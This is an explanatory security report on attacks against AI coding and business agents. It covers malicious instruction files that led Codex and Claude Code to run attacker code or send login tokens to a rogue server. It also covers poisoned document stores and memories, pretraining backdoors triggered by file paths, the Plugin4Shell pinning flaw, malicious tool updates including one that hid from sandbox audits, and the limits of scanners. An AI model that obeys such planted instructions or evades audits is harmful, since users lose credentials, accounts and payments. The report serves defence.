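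Codex follows the file only in trusted folders, and Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. In the tests, Codex ran the attacker's program in more than 90% of attempts, whatever task the user had given it. The researchers mostly used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and ran the real package once on an isolated machine.

The attack persisted because Codex changed its own settings before installing the package. Those settings apply to the whole computer, so every later Codex session ran the attacker's command, even in an unrelated project. Deleting the file from Downloads would not undo the settings change.

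For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a different file, with instructions to save a settings change that would send the agent's requests to a server they controlled. The server was disguised as a company's internal gateway. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change, and often refuses suspicious ones, but it complied in about half of the tests. Each request carries the user's login token, and the researchers used a captured token to take over the account. When Claude Code next started in that folder, their server could also pose as the AI model and send the agent commands to run. In about a fifth of the tests, the researchers ran code in the same session.

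The researchers found Claude much harder to fool, but the difference between 90% and 50% doesn't measure this well because the two files contained different requests. The number of people exposed is also uncertain. About half of Forever's customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, but customers of an agent security company may use agents more than most people.

Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent that obeys its instruction file is working as designed. But the design itself seems flawed, because Codex trusts the file on the grounds that the user once worked in the folder, and zero trust rejects this reliance on an earlier decision. An agent could ask before following an instruction file that has appeared since the user's last session.

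### Poisoned document stores

Many agents search a store of documents before they answer. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program finds the passages most relevant to a question and adds them to the context window. A poisoned document can affect any session that retrieves it until someone removes it.

PoisonedRAG was the first systematic attack of this kind. Its main result, as summarised in *Architecture Matters* (2026), a comparison of RAG systems, was that models gave the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time when there were five poisoned texts for each target question. The system retrieved five passages per question, so the poisoned texts could take up all five places. Later attacks needed only one document.

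*AgentPoison* (2024) extended the idea to the memories and knowledge bases of agents. Both attacks assume that the attacker can write directly to the store. This is realistic for a wiki that anyone can edit, but much less so for a company's private files. *Confundo* (2026) reports that existing attacks worked only when the RAG system did not preprocess the documents, for example because the documents were short. Real systems usually cut long documents into pieces, which can separate the parts of an attack.

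An attack's success also depends heavily on the model. The attack in *DenialRAG* (2026) uses a single document that names the correct answer, denies it and gives a reason to prefer a false one. *DenialRAG* compares this attack with four earlier ones on eight models from four companies. This attack was the most successful against Mistral-7B on all three sets of questions, but others did better against some other models. A company therefore can't assume that a success rate measured on one model applies to another.

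### Poisoned memories

An attacker can reach an agent's memory more easily than a private document store, because the agent itself writes to its memory. The attacker only needs to get the agent to read a document or message that leads it to save poisoned data.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid text in news articles, legal filings, code and other documents to make an assistant save a false memory about its user, such as a preference for uploading exported files to a certain address. They tested the attack on six models. It works only if the assistant saves the memory, retrieves it in a later session and then acts on it.

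When a false memory was in the context window and related to the task, agents acted on it in 60% to 89% of tests. The full attack, which first had to plant the memory, succeeded less often, and its success rate varied much more. When a separate program managed the memory, the attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones. Much of the difference between models came from the planting step, which worked in 5.5% of attempts on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 82.5% on DeepSeek V4-Pro.

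The researchers also tried 25 attacks by hand on live products. On both ChatGPT and Claude, 24 of them planted the memory. The researchers picked attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so the test shows that the results carry over to real products but doesn't measure how often a typical attempt succeeds.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed poisoned memories for longer. In its example, which could also apply to the invoice assistant, an email falsely states that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory that believes the email might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may save the statement as the user's preference and forward every invoice from then on.

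The team built 155 sequences of everyday tasks and tested them with five memory systems. In each run, they added poisoned text to one tool result, then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks. The table gives the share of runs in which an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session.

| Memory system | What it stores | Plain attack | Attack tuned to the memory system | After about 50 earlier conversations |
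|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 46% | 71% | 31% |
| Memora | Facts linked to past events | 39% | 67% | 45% |
| Graphiti | A graph of entities and their relations | 25% | 30% | 13% |
| Letta | Several levels of memory | 17% | 51% | 0% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 15% | 40% | 22% |

Most of the systems saved the poison almost every time, so they differed mainly in retrieving it. A-MEM searches its notes of whole sessions, which still contain the attacker's text. Graphiti also keeps the text but returns short facts drawn from it, which may omit the instruction. The figures in the last column are not directly comparable with the others because they come from a harder test, in which memory already held a long history and the tasks came from four areas.

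Poisoned data can take effect long after the agent first reads it. With A-MEM and the plain attack, the agent obeyed the instruction in 25% of runs during the session where it read it, and in 46% of runs during some later session. So in at least a fifth of the runs, the agent ignored the instruction at first and followed it later, and a company that watched only the first session would have concluded that the attack had failed.

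Poisoned memories can also produce new ones. An agent that forwards an invoice because of a false memory may save a note that it did so, and the next session then finds two entries that support each other. In the tuned attacks on A-MEM, about 63% of the later sessions that retrieved any poisoned entries retrieved at least one of these newer ones. Deleting the original entry is therefore not enough to clean the memory.

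Two other studies suggest that convenience makes this worse. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compares two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, and finds Hermes much easier to poison. Hermes saves information more freely and adds its saved memory, unchecked, to the model's standing instructions at the start of each session. In *MemPoison* (2026), all ten agents tested were vulnerable, and poison did more damage when it came through a tool result or another agent than from the user. This matters for the invoice assistant, which gets most of its information through tools.

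Most of these figures come from simulated tasks, but Pulipaka and colleagues cite reports from Palo Alto Networks and Microsoft that malicious web pages and planted recommendations can corrupt assistants' memory in realistic settings.

### Poisoned training data

A company can't remove something a model learned in training as easily as it can wipe an agent's memory. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Through this text, an attacker may try to plant a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input.

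In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities found that poisoning a model takes a near-constant number of documents, regardless of the size of its training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random words.

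Models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training data included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its data. An attacker might manage to publish 250 web pages, but even 0.1% of a large model's training data would be an enormous amount of text.

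This result alone is weak evidence that poisoned data can steer an agent, because the backdoor made the model produce gibberish rather than take an action such as sending a payment. The researchers also measured the effect during the first stage of training. The later stages, which turn a model into an assistant or agent, might remove the backdoor. In a related experiment with a trigger that switched the model's language, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

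They also ran experiments closer to what an attacker would want. They fine-tuned a finished model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on the amount of clean data. This could matter to a company that fine-tunes a model on its own correspondence, because strangers wrote some of it.

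A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that poisoned data in the first stage of training can survive the later stages and make an agent run an attacker's command. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical notes on which command to use in a certain situation. That command downloaded and ran a program from the attacker's server.

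The most effective trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on that company's machines. The largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the test requests. If each try were independent, running the command about 8% of the time would be enough to produce that figure. But an agent that works all day gets many tries, and the attacker needs only one to succeed. The 32-try rate rose steeply with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7%. A rare string of symbols worked much less well as a trigger, at 10.5% for the largest model.

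The attack used about 100 million tokens of poison, far more than the 420,000 in the 2025 study. But Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts, and the largest model still ran the command in some tests when only 0.0005% of its data was poison. That is about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in the 2025 study's 250 documents. The researchers trained only one model at each of these lower rates, so this is weak evidence that so little poison can hijack an agent. Both studies put the poison straight into the training data, while a real attacker would first have to get it past any filters the developer uses.

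This kind of backdoor is hard for the agent's owner to find. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never ran the command without the trigger. When the trigger is an ordinary file path, the context window contains nothing malicious for a filter to catch.

### Who wrote the passage?

Checking where data came from helps against a stranger who pretends to be a supplier. But verifying a website or sender only establishes who delivered the text, and somebody else may have written it. In ForcedLeak, the malicious text came from the company's own customer database.

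Error reports have the same weakness. Sentry collects crash reports from running software, and a developer may ask a coding agent to read them and fix the problem. The software sends its reports to an address, and anyone who knows that address can send one too. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that the security company Tenet found 2,388 organisations whose addresses were exposed. A single fake report could make an agent download and run a package, and agents at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code. A rule to trust Sentry would have let the attack through, because the fake report reached the agent through Sentry.

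The system therefore has to record the provenance of each passage. Suppose the invoice assistant receives an email from a printing firm that the company has used for years. The firm's clerk wrote two lines asking for prompt payment. Below them is a forwarded message from a "payments partner" with new bank details, and the attached PDF comes from a subcontractor. A check on the sender's domain correctly shows that the email came from the printing firm, but that one result is then applied to text by three different people.

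A more careful system would label the clerk's lines as coming from the supplier and the forwarded message as coming from an unknown person. It should not rely on the name at the top of the forwarded message, since anyone could have typed it. The company could then let the agent use the clerk's lines to answer a question about the due date, while preventing the forwarded message from changing an account number.

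The label also has to stay attached when the assistant saves notes to memory. If it saves "the printing firm has a new account", nothing in that sentence will later show that the account number came from a stranger. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a proposal from the security company Forcepoint to store each memory with its source and a record of whether the user has confirmed it. When a new memory contradicts an old one, the system would hold the new one back until the user decides. The invoice assistant would then keep the old account number until the accounts clerk had checked the new one.

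## What do signatures and version pinning prove?

A company can compare the invoice assistant's formatting skill with an approved version, which it can't do with a new invoice. Software developers have built several tools for such checks, and most also work on skills and plugins. These tools can show that a component is the one the company approved, or that a particular developer published it, but not that it is harmless.

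### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 64 characters for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. The reviewer stores the hash of the approved skill, and a program computes the hash again each time the assistant loads the skill. If the two hashes match, the files are identical to the ones the company approved.

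This only works if the stored hash is safe. Projects often publish hashes, also called checksums, next to the files. That protects against a damaged download, but not against someone who controls the page. Pillar Security describes an attacker who took over a popular open-source project and deleted 97 of its releases together with their checksums. Someone with that much access could also have replaced both a file and its checksum. The company should keep its own copy of the hash where the skill's author can't change it.

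A developer who signs files has a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. Signing software hashes the file and uses the private key to produce a digital signature from the hash. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the file and the key. A valid signature proves that someone who had the private key signed exactly these bytes.

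A key identifies a signer only if the company knows whose key it is and trusts that nobody else has it. Websites and many software publishers rely on certificate authorities, organisations that vouch for who owns a key. In October 2026 a researcher reported that eight certificates run by one such authority, eMudhra, had private keys so weak that anyone could work them out from the public certificates. According to Kudelski Security, anyone who did this could issue certificates for any website, and affected software would accept them. eMudhra revoked the eight certificates the next day, but many programs don't check for revocations and will keep trusting them until they are updated. Nobody has confirmed an attack that used the weak keys.

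An attacker can also take over the genuine publisher. In May 2026 attackers compromised Durabletask, a Microsoft package, and used it to push infected packages to PyPI. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that GitHub later took 73 Microsoft-related repositories offline after a worm (malware that spreads by itself) infected them, probably because nobody had properly disabled the credentials stolen in the first attack. Users who correctly confirmed that the Durabletask repository belonged to Microsoft would still have been at risk.

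GitHub's Copilot cloud agent has signed every commit (a saved change to a project's files) since April 2026. According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), the signature gives confidence that the agent made the commit and that nobody has tampered with it. But the signature would be equally valid if a poisoned document had led the agent to write a backdoor in that commit.

### Commits, builds, component lists and registries

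Most skills and plugins come from repositories managed with Git, a program that records each version of a project as a commit. Git identifies each commit by a 40-character hash computed from the contents of all the files and the commits before it, so pinning a plugin to a commit fixes every file in the repository. A branch is a name that its owner can move to a new commit at any time. Red Hat (2026) warns that anyone who reinstalls an unpinned plugin gets whatever is on the default branch at that moment, so a single malicious commit reaches everyone who installs afterwards.

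A pin covers only what is in the repository. In Red Hat's example, a skill invokes a command, which calls a script, which contacts an MCP server. The user has agreed to one installation, but the pin fixes only the skill, the command and the script, not the server or anything the script downloads while it runs.

A prebuilt package can differ from its published source code. The backdoor in XZ Utils, for example, depended on a file that was in the release archive but missing from the public repository. A build attestation is a signed statement of how a package was made, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that sets out what the statement should contain and how hard it should be to forge. A build service fetches the source code at one commit, builds the package, and signs an attestation that records the package's hash, the repository, the commit and the service's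 identity. Before installing the package, the company's software checks the signature, checks that the package's hash matches the recorded one, and confirms that the repository and build service are the ones it expected.

Sigstore is a free service for signing software without a permanent private key that someone could steal. A developer or build service logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links a temporary key to that account and expires within minutes. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log that nobody can edit unnoticed. Someone who hijacks the account can still produce valid signatures, but the real owner can discover them by checking the log.

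A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software, usually with their versions and often with their hashes. It is mainly useful after someone discovers a malicious or flawed library, because a company can search its SBOMs to find which programs contain it. An SBOM made before an agent starts can't include a library that the agent chooses to download during a task.

A registry adds rules about who may publish under a name. npm and PyPI also don't let a developer replace the files of a published version, so any change needs a new version number. Skill registries that only link to a GitHub address don't guarantee that a version's files will stay the same.

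For the formatting skill, the checks compare as follows:

| Check | What a successful check establishes | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The files are identical to the ones the company approved | The reviewer missed a harmful instruction |
| Signature | Someone with the author's private key signed these files | The author is dishonest, or a thief has the key |
| Pinned commit | The files are those of one exact commit, if the software compares what it received | The scripts download other code when they run |
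| Build attestation | A known build service made the package from a known commit | The source code is malicious |
| Bill of materials | The supplier listed these components | The list is incomplete, or a listed component is malicious |
| Registry | The registry supplied this version under this name | The account has changed hands, or the registry missed something harmful |

### Plugin4Shell

Even an exact check gives no protection if the software skips it. In September 2026 the security company AIR reported such a flaw, which it named Plugin4Shell, in four AI coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes pinning as the industry's answer to rug pulls. A marketplace reviews a plugin at one commit and pins that commit in its catalogue, and the agent should install only that commit.

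To exploit the flaw, an attacker must control the plugin's repository, either by writing the plugin or by taking over someone else's repository, as in SkillJacking. As Constantin explains in *Plugin4Shell* (2026), an article for The Next Web, Git allows almost any branch name, including one that looks exactly like a commit hash. When a name could refer to either a branch or a commit, Git chooses the branch. An attacker could therefore name a branch with the approved commit's hash and put different code in it. Claude Code, Codex and Copilot requested the approved commit, received the attacker's branch, and treated the installation as a success. Gemini CLI fetched the right commit but then selected it by a general label that a branch could also imitate.

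The attack didn't require breaking Git's hash function, because the agents never compared the hash of the attacker's code with that of the approved commit. The two hashes were different, so any comparison would have exposed the mismatch. To prevent this, an agent has to check which commit is actually there after Git has put the files in place, and stop if it is not the pinned one. According to Constantin, the fix takes one line of code.

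The flaw also affected plugins people had already installed. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, and Help Net Security quotes AIR as saying that the same faulty step runs again during these updates. When the marketplace moves a pin to a newer reviewed commit, the agent can fetch the attacker's code without the user doing anything.

A marketplace can't solve this alone, because it supplies only the hash, which the agent then turns into files on the user's computer. A marketplace could accept only plugins hosted on services that, like GitHub, forbid branch names resembling hashes. That would exclude Bitbucket and self-hosted servers, which the agents officially support, and AIR points out that it wouldn't fix the version of the flaw in Gemini CLI.

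AIR found the flaw in May and told the vendors in June. Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179, released on 16 June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found no mention of the fix in that version's release notes, so a user reading them would have seen no reason to update quickly. OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0 and listed the change publicly.

Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR published. GitHub responded that its platform blocks branches and tags that imitate commit hashes. ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* also reports the researchers' reply that Copilot accepts repositories on other hosts. Their reply seems right, because the flaw is in Copilot, which can install plugins from hosts that GitHub's rule doesn't cover.

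Google is retiring Gemini CLI and will not fix it, so existing installations stay vulnerable. Google advises users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity, which was built without this pinning system, according to Help Net Security. Switching avoids the flaw, but a company that relied on pins loses them.

AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and said in its announcement that customers using them were not affected, so it gains from making the problem sound serious. The fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI are good evidence that the flaw was real. However, AIR's statement that millions of agents were vulnerable doesn't mean that anyone attacked them.

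### An experiment with malicious updates

Version pins are meant to prevent unreviewed updates. In November 2026, in an experiment called ETUDE, Kan and colleagues measured what a malicious update can do when nothing checks it. They tested seven agent programs: Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, Claude Code, DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Pi and Goose.

In the main test, the user asked the agent to tidy a piece of text with a small formatting tool. The researchers first installed a harmless version, which passed a review of its code. They then replaced it with a version that did the same job and also carried out one of three harmful actions:

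- It read a file of fake credentials and sent it to a server.
- It placed an order through a test service.
- It overwrote an unrelated research note.

The tool's name, description and inputs stayed the same, so the model received no new text about the tool. The researchers judged whether an attack had succeeded by checking the server, the order system or the note itself, rather than the agent's account of what it had done.

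The attack succeeded in all but two of 2,100 runs, and the agent returned the correct text in 99.6% of them. The paper's overall figures are lower, with a 97.6% attack success rate and 95.9% of legitimate tasks completed, apparently because they include runs with other models, where the attack's success rate ranged from 80% to 100%. The attack also worked with tools that calculated statistics and made calendar files. Most failures with these tools occurred when the model passed badly formatted data to the statistics tool, which stopped before doing either its real job or the harmful one.

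For comparison, the researchers put the harmful request in the updated tool's description, so the attack required the model to read it and make an extra tool call. This succeeded in only 20.2% of runs. Among programs using the same model, Claude Code made the extra call in 297 of 300 runs and OpenCode made it in none. The researchers think the programs' own instructions may affect whether the model treats the added request as a normal part of using the tool.

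The researchers also submitted the malicious versions for review before the first installation. The reviewer, a language model working with a Cisco scanner, blocked every tool with malicious code in all 105 rounds. The attack therefore depended on showing a harmless version first. The agent programs don't include this review by default. The researchers added it to test whether a check at installation helps against a later update.

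Code inside a tool runs whenever the agent calls the tool, and an updated tool kept its old permissions, which helps explain the success rate near 100%. The researchers wrote the tools and switched the versions themselves, using each program's normal way of reloading a tool, so their figures don't measure how often agents pick up malicious updates in ordinary use.

### Can a company tell a malicious update from a harmless one?

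Kan and colleagues next tested three defences on the same updates. Requiring an exact hash match would have blocked every malicious update, but also every legitimate one until somebody approved it. For a less strict rule, the researchers used TLSH, which produces similar hashes for similar files. Subtracting one hash from the other gives a distance, and the rule accepts any update whose distance is below a chosen limit.

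No limit on an update's distance from the original stopped all three malicious updates without also blocking legitimate ones. The malicious updates were at distances of 145, 156 and 233. Of 40 legitimate updates, the 20 that added features were at distances between 173 and 221. A limit strict enough to stop all three attacks also blocked 22 legitimate updates, including every new feature. A limit that let all 40 through stopped only one attack. In a separate check, the team made a malicious change to one file of GitHub's own MCP server, and the distance was 3. Genuine changes between two releases of that server mostly had distances of 1 to 14, so the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is harmful.

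Code review rejected 98.3% of malicious updates when the code was readable, but only 6.7% after PyArmor scrambled it. PyArmor is a program for scrambling Python code that companies also use to protect their intellectual property. With the scrambled code, the attack succeeded in 85.0% of runs. Two other scanners, SkillFortify and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, didn't distinguish the 3 malicious packages from the 20 legitimate ones. SkillFortify rejected every readable package and accepted every scrambled one, while SkillSpector did the reverse.

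SkillSpector's result still suggests a workable rule for the invoice assistant, which is to refuse any skill whose code a reviewer can't read. The company would lose some commercial tools, but developers have little reason to hide how a formatting skill works.

The third defence, runtime auditing, runs a tool in an isolated environment and watches what it does. It raised an alarm in all 30 audits of malicious updates and in none of the 30 audits of harmless tools, and scrambling the code made no difference. But an audit can only detect what the tool does during the test. The researchers wrote one version that attacked only on certain inputs, and another that detected the isolated environment and did nothing malicious there. The second passed all ten audits and then carried out the attack in all ten ordinary runs. It relied on a detail of the researchers' set-up, so a different test environment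 might have caught it, though other environments may also have details that a tool could detect.

In a separate test with long documents, an audit took nearly two minutes on average and cost about 0.7 cents in model fees, compared with 18 seconds and about 0.5 cents for a code review. Kan and colleagues count this as a limitation, since covering more inputs takes more audits. The expense seems minor for a company that updates a handful of tools a month. The greater problem is that a clean result doesn't show how the tool will behave with untested inputs.

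### Approving a version instead of a name

Kan and colleagues conclude that permission should apply only to the exact code someone reviewed, and should lapse when that code changes. A company can use a program on its own computers to hash a tool's code and the libraries it uses. If the hash changes, the tool needs a new review before it can run again. Sigstore and SLSA can add evidence that an update came from the expected publisher and build service. Kan and colleagues stress that such evidence will "certify which code runs, never what it does", because a developer can sign a malicious update as easily as a good one.

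The paper also cites ETDI, a proposal that Bhatt, Narajala and Habler published in 2025 for making tool definitions harder to change unnoticed. A tool's provider signs a definition containing the tool's name, version, description and required permissions. To change any of these, the provider has to sign a new version. The agent's software verifies the signature, compares the definition with the one the user approved, and asks for approval again if the version or the permissions have changed. ETDI expresses the permissions through OAuth, a common standard for giving one program limited access to another.

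This would help against a tool that changes its description after approval, as in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration, and would catch a currency tool that later requested access to email. An ETUDE-style update is harder to detect because the visible definition doesn't have to change. To detect it, the agent's software would need a hash of the code in the definition and would have to check it against the code it was about to run.

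Renewed approval works only if someone reviews the changes carefully. If the accounts clerk is asked to approve every spelling correction, the clerk will probably start approving everything without reading it. Showing only what has changed since the last approved version would shorten the review. When a script has changed, someone who can read code should review it, but the clerk could still decide whether a new permission makes sense for the task.

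A model developer can apply the same method to a model. A downloadable model consists of large files of numbers. In model signing, the developer hashes each file, lists the hashes and signs the list. Anyone who downloads the model can then confirm that nobody replaced the files on the way. Signing doesn't protect against poisoned training data, because the data has already affected the model when the developer signs it. The invoice assistant's company can't use model signing, because it sends its text to a provider's service and never receives the model.

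### The cost of staying on an old version

Pinning a version blocks good updates as well as bad ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* describes a flaw in OpenCode, one of the agents in the ETUDE experiment. On Windows, a malicious MCP server could run code on a developer's computer while OpenCode was signing in to the server. The flaw was in every version from 1.0.137 to 1.18.32. OpenCode's developer, Anomaly, fixed it in version 1.18.33 on 28 September 2026.

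Anomaly published no security advisory, and the flaw received no CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Security programs that look for outdated software use these entries, so they couldn't detect the flaw. A company that had pinned OpenCode in August would have kept a critical flaw, even though every hash was correct, until it learned of the problem another way. Companies that had pinned a version of Claude Code from before the Plugin4Shell fix faced the same risk, because the release notes didn't mention the fix.

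One compromise is to wait a few days before accepting each new version, in the hope that someone else finds any malware first. GitHub announced a firewall in October 2026 that can do this for npm packages. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install* (2026), it also blocks known malware and versions with critical vulnerabilities, and each company can set its own waiting period. The checks apply to coding agents as well as people. The vulnerability rule partly makes up for the delay, because it can push a company to replace a dangerous old version. The rule probably wouldn't have helped with OpenCode, where there was no public entry to match.

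The benefit of waiting depends on how closely other people watch the registry. A one-day delay would have avoided the Paperclip attacker's two PyPI packages, which researchers caught within hours, but a delay of a few days would not have stopped the same attacker's skills, which stayed on skills.sh for weeks. Waiting is also the wrong response to an urgent security fix, so a company needs a way to review such fixes and let them through early.

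Pinning is the better choice for the formatting skill. The skill lays out payment records and doesn't need frequent updates, so the company can review each new version before moving the pin. But attackers constantly look for flaws in coding agents and libraries that handle data from the internet. For these, staying several months behind may be more dangerous than accepting a release after a short delay.

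### The currency tool

The company can't pin the invoice assistant's currency tool, because the tool runs on another firm's server and the company never receives any code to hash. It can still check the server's certificate, which shows that the connection leads to the firm's domain, provided the authority that issued it is trustworthy. A gateway can store a hash of the tool's name, description and list of inputs when the tool is approved, compare it with a new hash whenever the server sends them again, and block the tool if the two differ. This would catch an added instruction to include suppliers' bank details in every request. If the firm signed its tool definitions under a scheme like ETDI, the company could also tell whether a change came from the firm.

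None of these checks would detect a change in the server's behavior if its description stayed the same. The firm, or someone who had broken into its server, could start recording every amount the assistant converts or returning slightly wrong rates. The company can't review the server's code, and an audit in an isolated environment would show only the answers given during the test, which could differ from those in normal use. A local tool such as postmark-mcp is easier to deal with, because pinning its fifteenth version would have kept out the malicious sixteenth.

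If the firm publishes its program, the company could run a reviewed copy on its own computer and pin that copy. The exchange rates would still come from outside, and they change every day, so no stored hash could confirm them. Before paying a large invoice, the company could compare the converted amount with one based on a central bank's published rate and have the clerk check any difference above, say, 1%.

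## Can scanners find a malicious skill or tool before it is installed?

Pinning keeps the invoice assistant on the version of the formatting skill that the company approved, but someone first has to decide whether that version is safe. The accounts clerk can't read code, and a small company may have nobody else who can. Many companies and registries instead use a scanner, a program that checks whether a skill or tool is malicious.

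In published tests, the best scanners catch more than 90% of malicious skills, often for less than a cent per skill. They do much worse against skills designed to evade them, and they can't detect an attack that isn't yet in the files they inspect. Most of their alarms are false because malicious skills are rare.

### Three kinds of scanner

The simplest scanners search a skill's files for signs of an attack, such as known malware or a command that downloads and runs a program. More advanced ones also follow data through the code, so they can detect when one line reads a password and another sends it off the computer. Both methods usually take seconds and give the same result every time, but they find only what someone has written a rule for. Wang and colleagues note that they can miss rewritten code and harmful requests in plain English. The ClawHavoc skills included such a request, an instruction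 to install a "prerequisite".

A language model can read the same files and judge what they are for. It may recognise that a formatting skill has no reason to open saved passwords, even if no rule covers that case. But the skill's text enters the model's context window, so the skill's author can try to influence the verdict.

Other scanners run the skill in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records which files the skill opens and which addresses it contacts. Like Kan and colleagues' runtime audits, this method works even on scrambled code but shows only what happens during the test. The test also needs an agent and a suitable task, because a skill's written instructions have no effect until an agent reads them.

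Scanners often have less to inspect in an MCP server. If the server runs on another firm's computer, they can read only the names, descriptions and inputs of its tools. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's MCP scanner on the tool lists from 1,907 agent sessions and concluded that it could not replace a detector trained on evidence from the running system. The invoice assistant's company could collect such evidence for a server on its own computer, but not for the currency tool.

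### How many malicious skills do scanners catch?

Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. Public registries use four of them, and the other two are community projects. The table shows the results for rules alone and, where a scanner uses a language model, for the model that gave it the best overall score.

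| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own scanner | Rules | 7.4% | 0% |
| skillscan-security | Rules | 85.1% | 50.4% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Rules | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Rules and Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | Rules | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | Rules and GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% |
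| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | Agent using GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% |
| skill-vetter | Agent using Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% |

The rules in one of ClawHub's scanners never flagged a benign skill, but they missed more than nine out of ten malicious ones. ClawHub runs other scanners too, so these results don't measure the registry's overall detection rate.

Adding a language model helped most when the harmful part was in plain English. On a set of such skills, Cisco's rules alone caught 7.5% of the malicious ones, and the rules and Qwen3.6 together caught 96.8%. Adding a model also produced more false alarms in Cisco's scanner, because the model can add findings or raise their severity but can't remove any. In SkillSpector, the model reviews every finding in a second step and discards those it can't confirm. With Qwen3.6, this step reduced false alarms from 17.3% to 7.0%, but the scanner then caught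 only 68.7% of malicious skills.

A more expensive model did not always do better. Running skill-vetter with GPT-5.4 cost over 400 times as much per skill as running it with Qwen3.6. GPT-5.4 caught only slightly more malicious skills, and it wrongly flagged 30.8% of benign ones, compared with 6.3% for Qwen3.6.

The same scanner can also give different verdicts on the same skill. Yang and colleagues ran each model-based scanner three times with Qwen3.6. On one set of skills from real registries, skill-vetter changed its verdict between runs on 33.3% of skills and AI-Infra-Guard on 64.3%. Overall accuracy changed much less because the errors partly cancelled out, but a company that scans one formatting skill once gets little benefit from that.

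Wang and colleagues built MALSKILLS, a detector that links suspicious steps across several files. In a smaller test, it caught 92 of 100 malicious skills from ClawHub and wrongly flagged 5 of 100 popular benign ones. Cisco's scanner, using the same language model, caught 93 but wrongly flagged 22 of the benign ones.

Wang and colleagues also tested MALSKILLS with parts removed. It caught only 27 malicious skills without the rules that extract sensitive operations from the code, and it flagged 49 benign ones without the language model that analyzes how these operations fit together. In this design, the rules mainly find suspicious operations, and the model is used to determine whether they have an innocent explanation.

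All 100 malicious skills in the test came from publicly reported incidents, so the results give little evidence of how well MALSKILLS detects new kinds of attack. Detection also varied widely with the model. MALSKILLS caught 70 of the malicious skills with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 95 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but with Gemini it wrongly flagged 24 benign ones.

There is less evidence about sandboxes. Wang and colleagues tested the scanning pipeline that Liu and colleagues had used to count malicious skills. It includes sandbox runs, but it caught only 9 of the 100. Wang and colleagues blame much of this poor result on the pipeline's first step, a rule-based filter that decides which skills go on to further checks, including the sandbox.

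*Scan Before You Install* (2026) found a similar problem in two scanners that use rules to pass apparently safe skills before a language model sees them. Of the risky skills the scanners missed in 556 test cases, they had labelled more than 97% as safe. Filtering first saves money, but a company that checks only a few skills has little reason to do it.

### Why do scanners make mistakes?

A scanner has to work out whether a suspicious operation is part of the skill's job. Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings that had led scanners to flag benign skills. Access to credentials, settings or other local data accounted for 36% of these findings. In one case, a scanner blocked a phone-calling skill because the skill sent an access key to the calling service. That service had issued the key, so the skill was only logging in.

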